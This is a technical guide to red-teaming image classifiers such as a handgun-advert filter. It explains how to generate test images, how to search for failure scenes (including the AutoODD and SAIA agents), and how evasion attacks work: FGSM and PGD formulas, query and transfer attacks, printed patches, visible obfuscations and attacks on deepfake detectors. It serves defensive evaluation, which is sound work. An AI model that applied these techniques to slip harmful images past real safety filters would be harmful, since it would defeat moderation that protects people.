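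If a classifier misses a handgun pasted onto a picture of a kitchen table, the cause may be the table, or it may be the pasting, which can leave a hard outline around the gun and shadows that fall the wrong way. To check, the team can cut the gun out of a photograph that the classifier gets right and paste it back onto the same background. If the classifier now misses the gun, the pasting caused the error. To check whether pasting causes false alarms, the team can paste a harmless object, such as a hairdryer, in the same way.

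Style changes keep an object's outline and replace its surface. Stylized-ImageNet, from 2018, repaints photographs in other textures. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, ResNet-101 classified only 22.7% of the repainted pictures correctly. Each picture keeps the label of the original photograph, which assumes that shape decides what an object is. Most people would agree with the label for a car painted in brushstrokes, but they might hesitate over a cat's outline filled with elephant skin.

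Generative models can also edit photographs. InstructPix2Pix, for example, changes a picture according to a written instruction, such as "make it night". Another technique, inpainting, erases a chosen region and has the generator fill it in, leaving the rest of the photograph unchanged. The tester chooses where the change happens but has less control over what appears there. The label again comes from the source photograph, and somebody has to check that it is still correct after the edit.

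A red team can also photograph real objects instead of generating images. Collecting ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with deliberately varied backgrounds and other conditions, involved 5,982 workers. But for testing a single filter on a legal object, an afternoon of taking photographs may still work better than using a renderer.

### Corruptions

A corruption is a standard way of spoiling an existing picture, such as blur. The label stays the same as long as people can still recognise the picture. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the pattern with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to ImageNet photographs:

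- **Noise:** Gaussian noise (the grain of low light), shot noise and impulse noise (scattered wrong pixels).
- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- **Digital:** contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. The tester controls both exactly, and a computer makes the pictures almost for free.

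Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich do not average the raw error rates. They compare each classifier with AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one type of corruption, the corruption error (CE) is the sum of the classifier's error rates at the five severities divided by AlexNet's sum:

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

E₁ to E₅ are the classifier's error rates, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 CE values. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a lower score is better. This example for fog uses invented error rates.

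| | Clean | Severity 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum of 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 200 |
| AlexNet | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 350 |

The classifier's CE is 200 / 350, or 57%. Its error rate is 30 points lower than the other network's both on clean pictures and at every severity of fog, so fog raises the two networks' error rates by the same amount. To measure that increase, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative CE, which subtracts each network's clean error rate from each of its five fog error rates before adding them up. In the example it is (200 − 50) / (350 − 200), or 100%, which means the classifier is no better than the other network at handling fog.

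Real classifiers have shown a similar pattern. From AlexNet to the later ResNet-50, the error on clean pictures fell from 43.5% to 23.9% and the mCE fell from 100% to 76.7%, but the relative measure improved little or not at all. If a report gives only the mCE, readers may think a classifier handles fog well when it is just more accurate in general.

Hendrycks and Dietterich built a second test that applies a series of more than 30 tiny changes to a photograph, such as sliding it sideways one pixel at a time, and measures how often the predicted label changes from one version to the next. The test needs no correct label because it only compares the classifier's answers with each other. A red team can therefore use it on pictures whose label is in dispute.

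Classifiers are now more likely to have been trained on images like the usual corruptions. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found pictures resembling the ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION, a huge collection of web images that many models train on. A model that copes with blur may do so because its training data included many blurred pictures. That is useful to the operator, but it is weak evidence of how the model will handle a kind of damage that was not in its training data.

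Li and colleagues devised six distortions that rarely appear on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other small pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large vision transformer sorting pictures into 16 broad categories was 99.8% accurate on clean pictures, but only 45.2% accurate on mosaics and 24.6% on pictures with stickers. After training on the same distortions, it reached 80.6% and 67.4%, so the distorted pictures still contained enough information for many correct answers. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants on most of the distortions. A very strong distortion can make a picture unrecognizable to people too, and then it is unclear whether a model's wrong answer should count as a failure.

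A classifier that does well on corrupted images can still do badly on images changed in other ways. Zhang and colleagues tested four training methods that lowered a ResNet-50's mCE, in the best case from 81.7% to 70.3%. None of them improved its accuracy on ImageNet-D, which stayed near 10%. The comparison is a little unfair, because one of the models used to select ImageNet-D was itself a ResNet-50. Still, a red team that has tested blur should not assume that it has covered odd backgrounds.

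Corruptions such as noise and blur are applied to existing images, so if the target images are illegal, only an organization legally allowed to hold them can run the test. Noise and blur can also be used to attack a particular classifier. In *Benchmark Generation Framework with Customizable Distortions for Image Classifier Robustness*, Sarkar, Ramesh Babu and colleagues apply them to the patches of an image where the classifier is most sensitive, which no longer tests how it performs in ordinary bad conditions.

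### Images that show nothing

The most extreme test images show nothing recognisable but still get a confident label. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, called them fooling images and made them with an evolutionary algorithm. Their program stored the highest-scoring image so far for each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. It picked one of these images at random, altered a copy and ran the copy through the classifier AlexNet. If the copy scored higher for any label than that label's stored image, it replaced that image.

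When the program altered individual pixels, the results looked like television static. After 20,000 rounds the median score was only 21.59%, although the static for 45 labels scored 99% or more. The program did better when it altered a small formula that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which produces stripes and repeated shapes. The median score reached 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these patterns had a feature of the labelled object, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background. The researchers concluded that the network tends to learn parts and textures rather than an object's overall structure.

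Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, get the same effect with a much simpler search. SPOOF starts from a black canvas and a chosen label. It picks a random pixel and one of its three colour values, sets that value at random and runs the classifier. It keeps the change if the score for the chosen label goes up and undoes it otherwise. SPOOF repeats this 50,000 times. It needs only black-box access, but the classifier has to return scores, because "accepted" or "rejected" alone would not show whether a change had helped.

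| Classifier | Median score for the chosen label | Labels for which SPOOF succeeded | Pixels changed | Time for all 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 96.9% | 89.1% | 2.4% | 0.20 hours |
| ResNet-50 | 98.0% | 96.0% | 1.3% | 0.58 hours |
| ViT-B/16 | 99.6% | 100% | 3.6% | 1.65 hours |

The canvases stay almost entirely black. The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, is the newest of the three classifiers and was the easiest to fool, with a median score of 95% after about 13,700 tries. SPOOF also works when it starts from a white canvas, though a little more slowly.

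The correct answer to such an image is "none of these", which an ordinary classifier cannot give. The softmax formula forces the scores to add up to 1, so some label has to score highest. The scores also depend only on the differences between the labels' raw numbers. If one label has a raw number of 12 and the other 999 have 0, the first scores 99.4%. It would score the same with every raw number 100 lower, as if every label fitted terribly. The score measures how much better one label fits than the others, but a reader can easily mistake it for how well that label fits.

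A classifier without a "none of these" option responds best to static by spreading its scores evenly, at about 0.1% for each of 1,000 labels, so that none reaches the operator's threshold. A red team can therefore count any label above the threshold as a false alarm. A filter that chooses between "weapon" and "no weapon" can correctly label static "no weapon". But a classifier that sorts weapons into pistols, rifles and knives has no correct label for static, so its operator would have to add an "other" label or a separate check that rejects unfamiliar images.

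Adding a label is not enough by itself. Gupta and colleagues gave each classifier a 1,001st label for fooling images and retrained it with 12,000 of them. When they then gave SPOOF three times as many tries, it again reached median scores of 97% or more on all three classifiers. The one clear success was against the older pixel-by-pixel evolution on ResNet-50, where the median score fell from 79.5% to 2.6% after retraining. The researchers retrained only the last layer of each network, so retraining the whole network might offer more protection.

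Making these images requires no photographs, though the search exploits what the classifier learned from real ones. How much the images matter depends on the threat model. They would not help a seller keep a gun advert up, but someone might use them to swamp the moderators with false alarms.

### Choosing a method

A team will usually combine several of these methods, depending on its access to the classifier and on what it may lawfully make.

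| Method | What the tester controls | Realism | Cost | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-image generation | Subject and setting, loosely | High | Low per picture, plus people to check them | The prompt |
| Generation with a strength dial | Type and amount of one change | High, falling with strength | One trained add-on per category and change, plus filtering | The category in the prompt |
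| Generation steered by the classifier | The wrong answer to aim for | Fairly high | About 1 to 4 minutes per picture, with white-box access | The prompt for the starting picture, or the classifier's first answer |
| Rendering | Angle, distance, light and position, exactly | Medium to high | High for the first picture of a category, then low | The three-dimensional model |
| Pasting, restyling and editing | Background, surface or a chosen region | Low to high, depending on the seams | Low, plus checking | The source photograph |
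| Corruption | Type and severity, exactly | High for mild damage, low for extreme damage | Almost none | The source photograph |
| Fooling images | The label to reach | None | Up to 50,000 runs of the classifier per picture with SPOOF | Always "none of these" |

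## How does a red team choose what to generate next?

Suppose a team is testing an aircraft detector and describes each scene by time of day, cloud cover, background, season and weather. If these categories have 3, 4, 6, 4 and 5 options, there are 3 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 = 1,440 possible scenes. The same description produces a different picture each time, so the team may want several pictures of each scene. At 16 per scene, it would need 23,040 pictures, and a sixth category with five options would raise that to 115,200. Few teams can make and check that many, so most have to choose which scenes to generate.

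### Grids, random draws and covering arrays

An exhaustive grid tests every scene. With enough pictures per scene, it finds any failure that depends only on the listed categories. But it uses most of its pictures on scenes that the model handles well, and some scenes make little sense, such as the 72 of the 1,440 that combine a clear sky with a thunderstorm.

Random sampling takes less effort and works well if failures are common. If the detector fails whenever it is both twilight and foggy, one scene in 15 is a failure, and 45 random scenes have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If it fails only when there are also tall mountains in the background, one scene in 90 is a failure, and the chance drops to about 40%.

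The team has to choose the scenes at random itself, because an image generator produces little variety when the prompt doesn't specify the scene. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) generated 40,000 pictures with a prompt that asked only for a car, then sorted them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car. The rarest combination made up less than 0.01% of the pictures. When the prompts named each combination equally often, every combination made up at least 0.5%.

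A covering array is a compromise between a grid and random sampling: a small set of scenes that includes every pair of options, or every triple, at least once. The idea comes from software testing. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors cause most software failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. In the aircraft example, covering every pair takes at least 30 scenes, because background and weather alone form 30 pairs. Covering every triple takes at least 120.

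A red team may need to test an image classifier on combinations of at least three features. Metzen and colleagues described pictures of minivans by viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 possible scenes. They chose 1,230 scenes that together included every combination of values for any three features, and generated 16 pictures of each. One of the weaknesses they found involved small orange minivans seen from behind in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 out of 1,000 such pictures "snowplow", but it did not mislabel an ordinary minivan picture when only one feature was changed.

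Even smaller designs are possible if each factor acts separately. Sarkar (2026) points out in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* that five factors with two options each have 32 combinations, but 8 well-chosen ones can be enough to estimate the effect of each factor. A design this small could easily miss the snowplow error, which depends on a combination of factors. Sarkar's analysis detected two weaknesses planted in a shape classifier, but it used 5,000 pictures, so it does not show that a few would be enough.

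### Using results to guide the search

Unlike grids, random draws and covering arrays, a guided search uses each result to help choose the next scene. A common tool for this is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the outcome for untested scenes from the results for similar ones and gives an uncertainty for each estimate.

In a simple version, a failure counts as 1, a pass as −1, and the estimate is 0 where there is no evidence. The similarity of two scenes at distance *d* is *k* = e^(−*d*), which is 1 for identical scenes and close to 0 for very different ones. After a single failure, the estimate for another scene is *k*, and its uncertainty (standard deviation) is √(1 − *k*²). With more results, the model weights each one by its similarity to the new scene and to the other tested scenes.

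The search then needs a rule for picking the next scene. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, describe a standard one, which picks the scene with the highest value of

estimate + λ × uncertainty

The tester chooses λ, which sets how much the search values the unknown. This example compares two untested scenes after one failure.

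| Scene | Distance from the failure | Estimate | Uncertainty | Value if λ = 1 | Value if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the failure | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 1.33 | 1.76 |
| Very different | 2 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 1.13 | 2.12 |

With λ = 1 the search stays near the known failure, and with λ = 2 it tries somewhere new.

Moss and colleagues compared their own guided search with four unguided methods on an artificial problem with two separate failure regions, giving each method 999 tests. About 48% of the guided tests found a failure, compared with 4% for a grid and 5% for random sampling. But the grid covered the space more evenly. The problem had only two variables, so the advantage may differ for image descriptions with many more variables.

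### AutoODD

The 1,440 aircraft scenes come from Martin, Patrikar and Scherer (2025), in *AutoODD*. Their method combines Gaussian processes with an agent, here a language model that decides which test to run next. ODD stands for operational design domain, the conditions under which a model works reliably. People first list the categories and the keywords in each. The search then repeats five steps:

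1. The agent considers the results so far and picks one keyword per category, such as "twilight", "overcast", "industrial area", "summer" and "heavy rain".
2. In a small fraction of rounds, called epsilon, a program overrides the agent's choice with one based on the Gaussian processes.
3. Another program turns the description into an image or other input.
4. The model under test passes or fails.
5. A text encoder turns the description into a list of numbers, so that descriptions with similar meanings lie close together. These numbers and the result update one Gaussian process per category.

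When the agent decides to stop, it summarises the failures in words.

The paper gives two versions of the override in step 2. In its algorithm, the program picks the description with the highest predicted chance of failure, weighted by how likely the scene is to occur in use. In its discussion, the program picks the description with the greatest uncertainty. Anyone who rebuilds AutoODD has to choose between them, because the first keeps the search near known weaknesses and the second spreads it out. The paper also states that any epsilon above zero guarantees coverage of all the scenes, which is easier to believe if the override picks the most uncertain description.

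The first experiment used handwritten digits in ten colours, which gave 100 combinations of digit and colour. The researchers trained small networks to name both the digit and the colour. They left every 7 out of one network's training data, everything cyan out of another's, and ten randomly chosen combinations out of a third's. AutoODD found failures much faster when a whole digit or colour was missing than when the missing combinations were random.

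A pattern in the failures reduces the number of tests needed to find them. If exactly ten of the 100 combinations fail and they are scattered at random, finding them all takes about 92 tests on average. If all ten share a digit or a colour, testing in random order finds the first failure after about nine tests on average. The other nine must be among the 18 combinations that have the same digit or colour as the first, so about 27 tests are enough.

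AutoODD did best with the missing colour. The researchers explain that the text encoder placed the digits closer together than the colours, so the search's success depends partly on how the encoder represents the keywords.

The second experiment tested AirTrack, a system that detects and tracks aircraft in video, this time without planted failures. OpenAI's GPT-4o made images from templates based on TartanAviation, an existing dataset of real images and video, and the researchers animated them with aircraft tracks from the dataset's videos. A team without any real images of its target could not copy this set-up.

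In the aircraft test, overrides based on the Gaussian processes found failures faster than random overrides, and found many more than the agent did without overrides. On the digits, the two kinds of override had performed about the same. Martin and colleagues conclude that a Gaussian process becomes more useful as the number of scenes grows. They also let the agent decide when to consult the Gaussian processes, but this worked worse than either kind of override, partly because the agent could choose scenes it had already tested. The paper plots these comparisons as curves without giving failure counts, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

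In the digit test, the agent's instructions said that repeating a test would never change the result. A team shouldn't assume this about generated images. If a classifier misses half the pictures of a scene, it has an even chance of passing a single test. When Metzen and colleagues planted weaknesses in a classifier, their method ranked the weak scenes poorly if it had only a few pictures of each, but came close to the best possible ranking with 16 of each.

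### An agent that tests its own explanations

AutoODD looks for scenes where a model fails. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes SAIA, an agent that tries to explain failures by finding which features of a picture, such as the background, raise or lower a classifier's score for an object. SAIA needs no list of categories.

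SAIA runs on a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that writes and runs short programs. It can generate images, edit them, run them through the classifier, and look up the real ImageNet photographs that score highest. It suggests possible explanations, tests them and chooses one. A separate copy of the language model then writes ten prompts for pictures that should score high if the explanation is right and ten for pictures that should score low. If the average scores of the two groups are too close, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In one case it first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears by educational settings. In the new pictures, bears with a child playing with them scored highest, so it revised the explanation.

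SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and never runs more than ten. Ten rounds cost about $3 at the time and took 10 to 20 minutes each.

The researchers tested SAIA on 130 classifiers they had built with 18 types of planted reliance, such as a bird detector's reliance on a beach setting, without which its score drops. SAIA's explanations predicted the classifiers' scores better after each round of self-checking, and they outperformed those of similar agents that did not check themselves. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 judged SAIA's explanation closer to the truth than the alternative about 60% of the time, a modest improvement over the 50% that would mean no difference.

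SAIA had more trouble when a classifier relied on two features. Of five classifiers that needed both features at once, such as a wooden bench on a beach, it found both features for four. Of another five that needed only one of the two, it found both for one. The researchers think SAIA tends to stop after finding one explanation. The same agent without self-checking found both features for none of the ten.

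SAIA also found that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to recognise pedestrians. Its average score was 0.54 on generated pictures with a crosswalk and 0.33 on those without. The gap was larger on real photographs, where the averages were 0.49 and 0.07. Other findings were weaker. CLIP gave teachers higher scores in classrooms than elsewhere, but the scores on real photographs were close, at 0.25 and 0.23.

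Biases in the image generator can make a classifier's biases harder to find. When prompted with "a person wearing a tie", the generator almost always produced a man, which makes it hard to tell whether a tie detector responds to the tie or the man. SAIA still found that the detector relied on a man being in the image, but it needed more rounds when the generator also favoured men. It was also worse at finding planted biases that run against stereotypes. The researchers suspect that biases in the language model limit which explanations it tests.

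### Exploiting a weakness or covering the space

A search that returns to a known weakness finds failures quickly, but they may all have the same cause. Moss and colleagues measured this trade-off by running parts of their method separately on the problem with two failure regions, giving each part 90 tests.

| What the search aims for | Tests that hit a failure | Coverage of the space (0 to 1) | Error in the estimated failure rate |
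|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain areas | 4% | 0.23 | 4% |
| Edges of known failure regions | 41% | 0.06 | 94% |
| Likely failures | 71% | 0.07 | 22% |
| All three in turn | 30% | 0.14 | 4% |

Searching for likely failures found the most failures but left most of the space untested. Alternating between search methods found fewer than half as many failures but covered twice as much of the space.

A high success rate can be misleading because it doesn't measure how many kinds of failure a red team has found. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write questions and image prompts that make a vision-language model give wrong answers. It succeeded in 91.1% of 20,000 attempts, compared with 21.4% before training. The training rewarded it whenever the target model disagreed with other models, whether or not the mistake was new. The researchers found more than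 20 kinds of failure, but the success rate would have been the same if every success had exposed the same kind.

Guided search can find a wider range of failures than random testing, but not on every task. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) grouped similar failures and counted how many groups each method reached. Guided search reached up to 3.6 times as many groups as random testing when the models described scenes in words, but about the same number when they answered questions about scenes.

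Coverage matters most when a search finds nothing. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, define a failure mode as a group of inputs, above some minimum size, on which a system performs worse than a set target. They prove that a passed audit can show that a system has no failure modes only if the search would eventually home in on one if any existed, and the budget is large enough. Rules that add uncertainty to the estimate, like the one with λ above, can meet the first condition, but a search that only revisits known failures does not.

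A team might start with a covering array, use most of the remaining tests to follow up failures, and keep some for scenes chosen at random.

### Failures outside the list

Even a full grid covers only the categories somebody thought of. The aircraft scenes have no category for the size of the approaching aircraft or for dirt on the lens. If the detector fails on small aircraft, it could still pass all 1,440 scenes if the aircraft in them happen to be large. If the size varies by chance, the failures will look random, and the agent may wrongly attribute them to the weather. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that people have to define the categories, and they plan a version with an open vocabulary.

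Some failures are also hard to put into words or pictures. Metzen and colleagues give the example of pictures that share a geometric layout, which a prompt can't easily describe. They also warn that the search can't reveal how the classifier treats a group of people the generator can't draw.

Free-text search removes the fixed list. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to rewrite a prompt repeatedly so that the resulting pictures score higher for a chosen label. If the score has not improved for three steps, the models are told to try a different scene, subject or action. The method needs only the classifier's scores and no example images. For a handgun filter, it might find that pictures of an empty shooting range score high for "weapon", which would point to a source of false alarms. It finds misses less directly, because it looks for high scores and a missed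 handgun has a low one.

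## Which attack types does an evaluation cover?

Even if the handgun filter correctly classifies every scene that the red team generates, a seller may still get a photograph past it by changing the pixels slightly, putting a sticker on the gun or tinting the picture green. A classifier that withstands one of these attacks may fail against another, so a red team has to say which ones it tried.

### What the attacker can change and know

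NIST's catalogue of attacks separates those made during training from those made once the model is in use. An attacker who controls some of the training data, the training code or the model itself can plant errors, including hidden triggers. Once the model is in use, most attackers control only the images they submit. Vassilev and colleagues use the term evasion for altering an input so that a finished model gets it wrong. An image altered this way is an adversarial example. The gun seller has no influence on training, so evasion is the only option.

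An evasion attack is targeted if it aims for one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do. The two are the same for a filter with only two labels, but targeted attacks are much harder than untargeted ones against a classifier with 1,000 labels.

Testers usually report an attack success rate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) defines this as the share of correctly classified images that the classifier gets wrong after the attack. If a filter catches 80 of 100 handguns and then misses 20 of those 80 after the attack, the rate is 25%. Comparing accuracy before and after can give a lower figure. If the attack also makes the filter catch 4 handguns it had missed, accuracy falls from 80% to 64%, a relative drop of only 20%. In the paper's tests, comparing accuracy understated the success rate by about 3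 percentage points on average.

The success rate also depends on what the attacker knows. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and found that "black-box" covers very different situations. They sort the attacks by four questions:

- Can the attacker submit trial images before the final one?
- Does the classifier return only a label, the scores of the top few labels, or every score?
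- How closely do the attacker's own images resemble the training data?
- Does the attacker have enough images to train a useful model?

The gun seller has about twenty trials, sees only "accepted" or "rejected", and can collect many gun photographs that may or may not resemble the filter's training data. Suya and colleagues think the case where an attacker has many images only loosely similar to the training data is perhaps the most relevant in practice, but they found no published attack designed for it.

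### Small changes within a bound

Researchers have mostly studied changes too small for people to notice, because the correct label then stays the same. They write the original picture as a list of numbers *x*, each between 0 and 1, and the change as a list *δ* of the same length. The attack has to keep the size of the change within a budget *ε*:

‖*δ*‖ₚ ≤ *ε*

The small *p* says how to measure size. The table applies the three usual measures to a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

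| Change | Largest change to any number (*p* = ∞) | Square root of the summed squares (*p* = 2) | How many numbers change (*p* = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every number changes by 1/255 | 0.004 | 1.52 | 150,528 |
| One black pixel turns white | 1 | 1.73 | 3 |

The two changes are about the same size by the middle measure, but the second is 255 times larger by the first measure. A budget therefore can't be interpreted unless the report states which measure it uses. Many studies limit how much any single number in the image can change, often to 8/255 or 16/255.

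With white-box access, an attacker can calculate which changes do the most harm. The calculation uses a loss, a number that rises as the classifier's score for the correct label falls. The gradient *g* lists how fast the loss rises or falls as each number in the picture increases. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, moving every number by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

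*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(*g*)

Here sign(*g*) is +1 where the gradient is positive and −1 where it is negative. The gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step may miss the best result. The iterated version, known as projected gradient descent, takes many smaller steps of size *α* and recalculates the gradient each time:

*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₜ + *α* · sign(*g*ₜ))

After each step, "clip" brings any number outside the allowed range back to within *ε* of its original value and between 0 and 1.

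A classifier can withstand the one-step method and fail against the iterated one. A defence can also make the gradient useless to a standard attack without making the classifier any safer. Vassilev and colleagues describe one study that bypassed 10 methods of detecting adversarial examples and another that defeated 13 published defences with attacks tailored to each. If the operator has added a defence, the red team should therefore tailor an attack to it.

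### Why random noise is a weak test

A simple classifier shows how much the direction of a change matters. It multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers in a picture by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results to get a raw "weapon" score. The attacker may change each number in the picture by 1/255.

An attacker who knows the weights lowers every number with a positive weight and raises every number with a negative one. All the changes push the score down, so it falls by

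150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

Random noise of the same strength raises or lowers each number by the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel out, and the typical movement (standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of changes:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

If the raw score for "weapon" starts at 3 and the raw score for "no weapon" is fixed at 0, the softmax formula gives a "weapon" score of 0.95. Random noise leaves that score at 0.95, while the deliberate attack lowers it to 0.05. Both change every pixel value by the same amount, and neither is likely to be visible.

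More random tries would not help, because the noise would have to move the raw score almost 200 times as far as it typically does to bring it down to 0, and that will not happen in a million tries. Stronger noise would not match the attack either, because it would have to be 388 times stronger. Each number would then change by about 1.5, when the whole range from black to white is 1.

Real classifiers are more complex, but for small changes to the image the gradient plays the same role as the weights. Passing a noise test therefore shows that the classifier copes with that kind of noise, such as grain from a cheap camera, but gives almost no evidence of how it would handle a deliberate attack.

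### Attacks without access to the weights

An attacker who can't see the weights can estimate the useful directions by submitting trial images, called queries. In the simple classifier, changing one number by 1/255 moves the raw score by only 0.00004. A system that returns very precise scores would reveal this change, but one that returns only "accepted" or "rejected" would almost always give the same answer as before. Practical attacks change many numbers at once so they need fewer queries.

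Suya and colleagues found that an attack's success depends heavily on what information the classifier returns. With 10,000 queries per picture, the best attack that used only labels succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that used every score succeeded almost always. These were targeted attacks, and untargeted ones usually need fewer queries. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, which is still far more than the seller's twenty uploads.

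Another approach, the transfer attack, needs no queries. The attacker calculates the changes on a stand-in model, such as one downloaded from the internet, and submits the altered picture to the real classifier. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make similar mistakes.

Attackers can also combine transfer and queries. Suya and colleagues first tried pictures that fooled four stand-in models, and used queries only on the pictures that failed to transfer. This reduced the average number of queries from 2,317 to 117, with a success rate of 100% in both cases. An evaluation that tests queries and transfer separately could therefore underestimate an attacker who has a good stand-in model.

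Testers can underestimate transfer attacks by stopping too soon. One method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when the researchers let it run longer. The altered pictures fooled the stand-in model almost immediately, so success there was a poor guide to when to stop. Success rates also depend on how much an attack is allowed to change the picture. With a limit of 16/255, almost all the untargeted attacks worked nearly every time on ordinary models, but with a limit of 8/255, some succeeded less than 60% of the time.

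Suya and colleagues also criticise evaluations that ignore how success varies across examples and tasks. A success rate of 20% could mean every kind of handgun picture is somewhat vulnerable, or that the attack always works on pistols against dark backgrounds and never on anything else. The operator would need a different fix in each case, so a red team should keep the result for every picture as well as the overall rate.

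### Patches and physical objects

A patch attack changes a small part of the picture, and the attacker can alter that part as much as they like. The patch is usually easy to see, but people can still recognise the rest of the picture. Attackers can design one patch to work on many pictures, so they don't have to calculate a new one for each.

A printed patch also has to work from different distances and angles, in different light and through different cameras. Designers therefore simulate many of these conditions and choose the pattern that works best on average, a technique called expectation over transformation. Vassilev and colleagues describe printed spectacle frames that misled face recognition systems, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs.

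Criminals may not need calculated patterns to fool a face check. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks, some of which used masks, deepfakes or pictures of other people. US prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences past ID.me as part of a $2.5 million benefit fraud.

To test physical attacks on the handgun filter, a red team could put a sticker with a printed pattern on a replica gun and photograph it from several angles. It should take the same photographs with a plain sticker of the same size. If the filter misses the gun with both stickers, the cause may be that the sticker covers part of the gun. A pattern that works when the team pastes it into an image file may stop working once printed, so each version needs its own test.

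### Visible changes without a pixel bound

Someone who wants to get a picture past a filter doesn't need to hide the alteration, as long as people can still see what the picture shows. *Benchmarking Robustness to Adversarial Image Obfuscations* (Stimberg, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2023) tests classifiers against such visible alterations. It applies 22 kinds to ImageNet photographs, such as colour patterns, swirls, overlaid icons and photographs inserted into other scenes. The alterations resemble ones that people had used to try to get past Google's image filters.

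The researchers made each alteration as strong as they could while keeping the subject recognisable. They allowed at most 2 unrecognisable pictures in a sample of 50. Classifiers had to sort the altered pictures into 16 broad categories.

The best model, a vision transformer, classified 99.1% of the unaltered pictures correctly. On three alterations that the researchers reserved for testing, its accuracy was 86.6%, 89.3% and 71.5%. It got all three versions right for only 61.9% of the pictures. An attacker who tried all three would therefore succeed at least once on 38% of the pictures, although the average failure rate across the three alterations was about 18%.

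Training on known alterations did not prepare models for new ones. A ResNet-50 trained on 19 alterations scored between about 81% and 94% on each of them, but got all three versions of the alterations held back from training right for only 5.4% of the pictures. Training against small bounded changes made models worse at handling the visible alterations.

Zimmerli and colleagues tested 36 models on six groups of image changes, including colour shifts, geometric patterns laid over the picture, and artistic styles. The average attack success rate ranged from 10.3% for the largest version of DINOv2, a model trained without labels on carefully selected pictures, to nearly 50% for ResNet-50. Attacks on a model ten times as large had a success rate about 13 percentage points lower on average. Ten times as much training data went with a drop of about 3 points, but this shrank to about half a point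 when the researchers accounted for the fact that larger models also tend to have more training data.

Six people also sorted pictures covered by one of the strongest patterns into ten categories. They were right more than 93% of the time at every strength, so the pictures were still recognisable. At the highest strength, even the best of the five models in this comparison got about 13% wrong. Training a ResNet-50 on such patterns helped it with new shapes but not with new colours. A red team that checks a repaired filter should therefore change the colours as well as the shapes.

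### Detectors of AI-made images

Detectors that classify pictures as real or AI-made have faced most of these attacks. In *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*, Carlini and Farid (2020) attacked a detector that had worked well on pictures from many generators. They measured its performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a randomly chosen fake a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real picture. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

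| Attack | What the attacker changed | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bounded change | Each pixel, by at most 1/255 per colour value | 0.966 | 0.0005 |
| Patch | About 1% of the picture, with the same patch on every fake | 0.966 | 0.085 |
| Change inside the generator | One internal setting, the same for every fake | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Transfer attack | Small changes calculated on a separate detector | 0.96 | 0.22 |

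The first three attacks used white-box access. For the transfer attack, Carlini and Farid trained their own detector, which was less accurate than the target, with an AUC of 0.85. The attack still pushed the target's performance well below random guessing.

One early version of the attack made changes so small that saving the picture as an ordinary image file erased them. A red team should therefore save and reload each altered picture before testing, because an attacker would have to upload a saved file.

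Carlini and Farid think real attackers would have easier options. Resizing, cropping or recompressing a fake often reduced detection by more than ten percentage points. Someone who needs a fake profile photograph can also keep uploading different faces until the detector misses one. If the detector catches 90% of fakes and each upload is independent, this takes ten uploads on average, and the chance of at least one success in twenty uploads is 88%.

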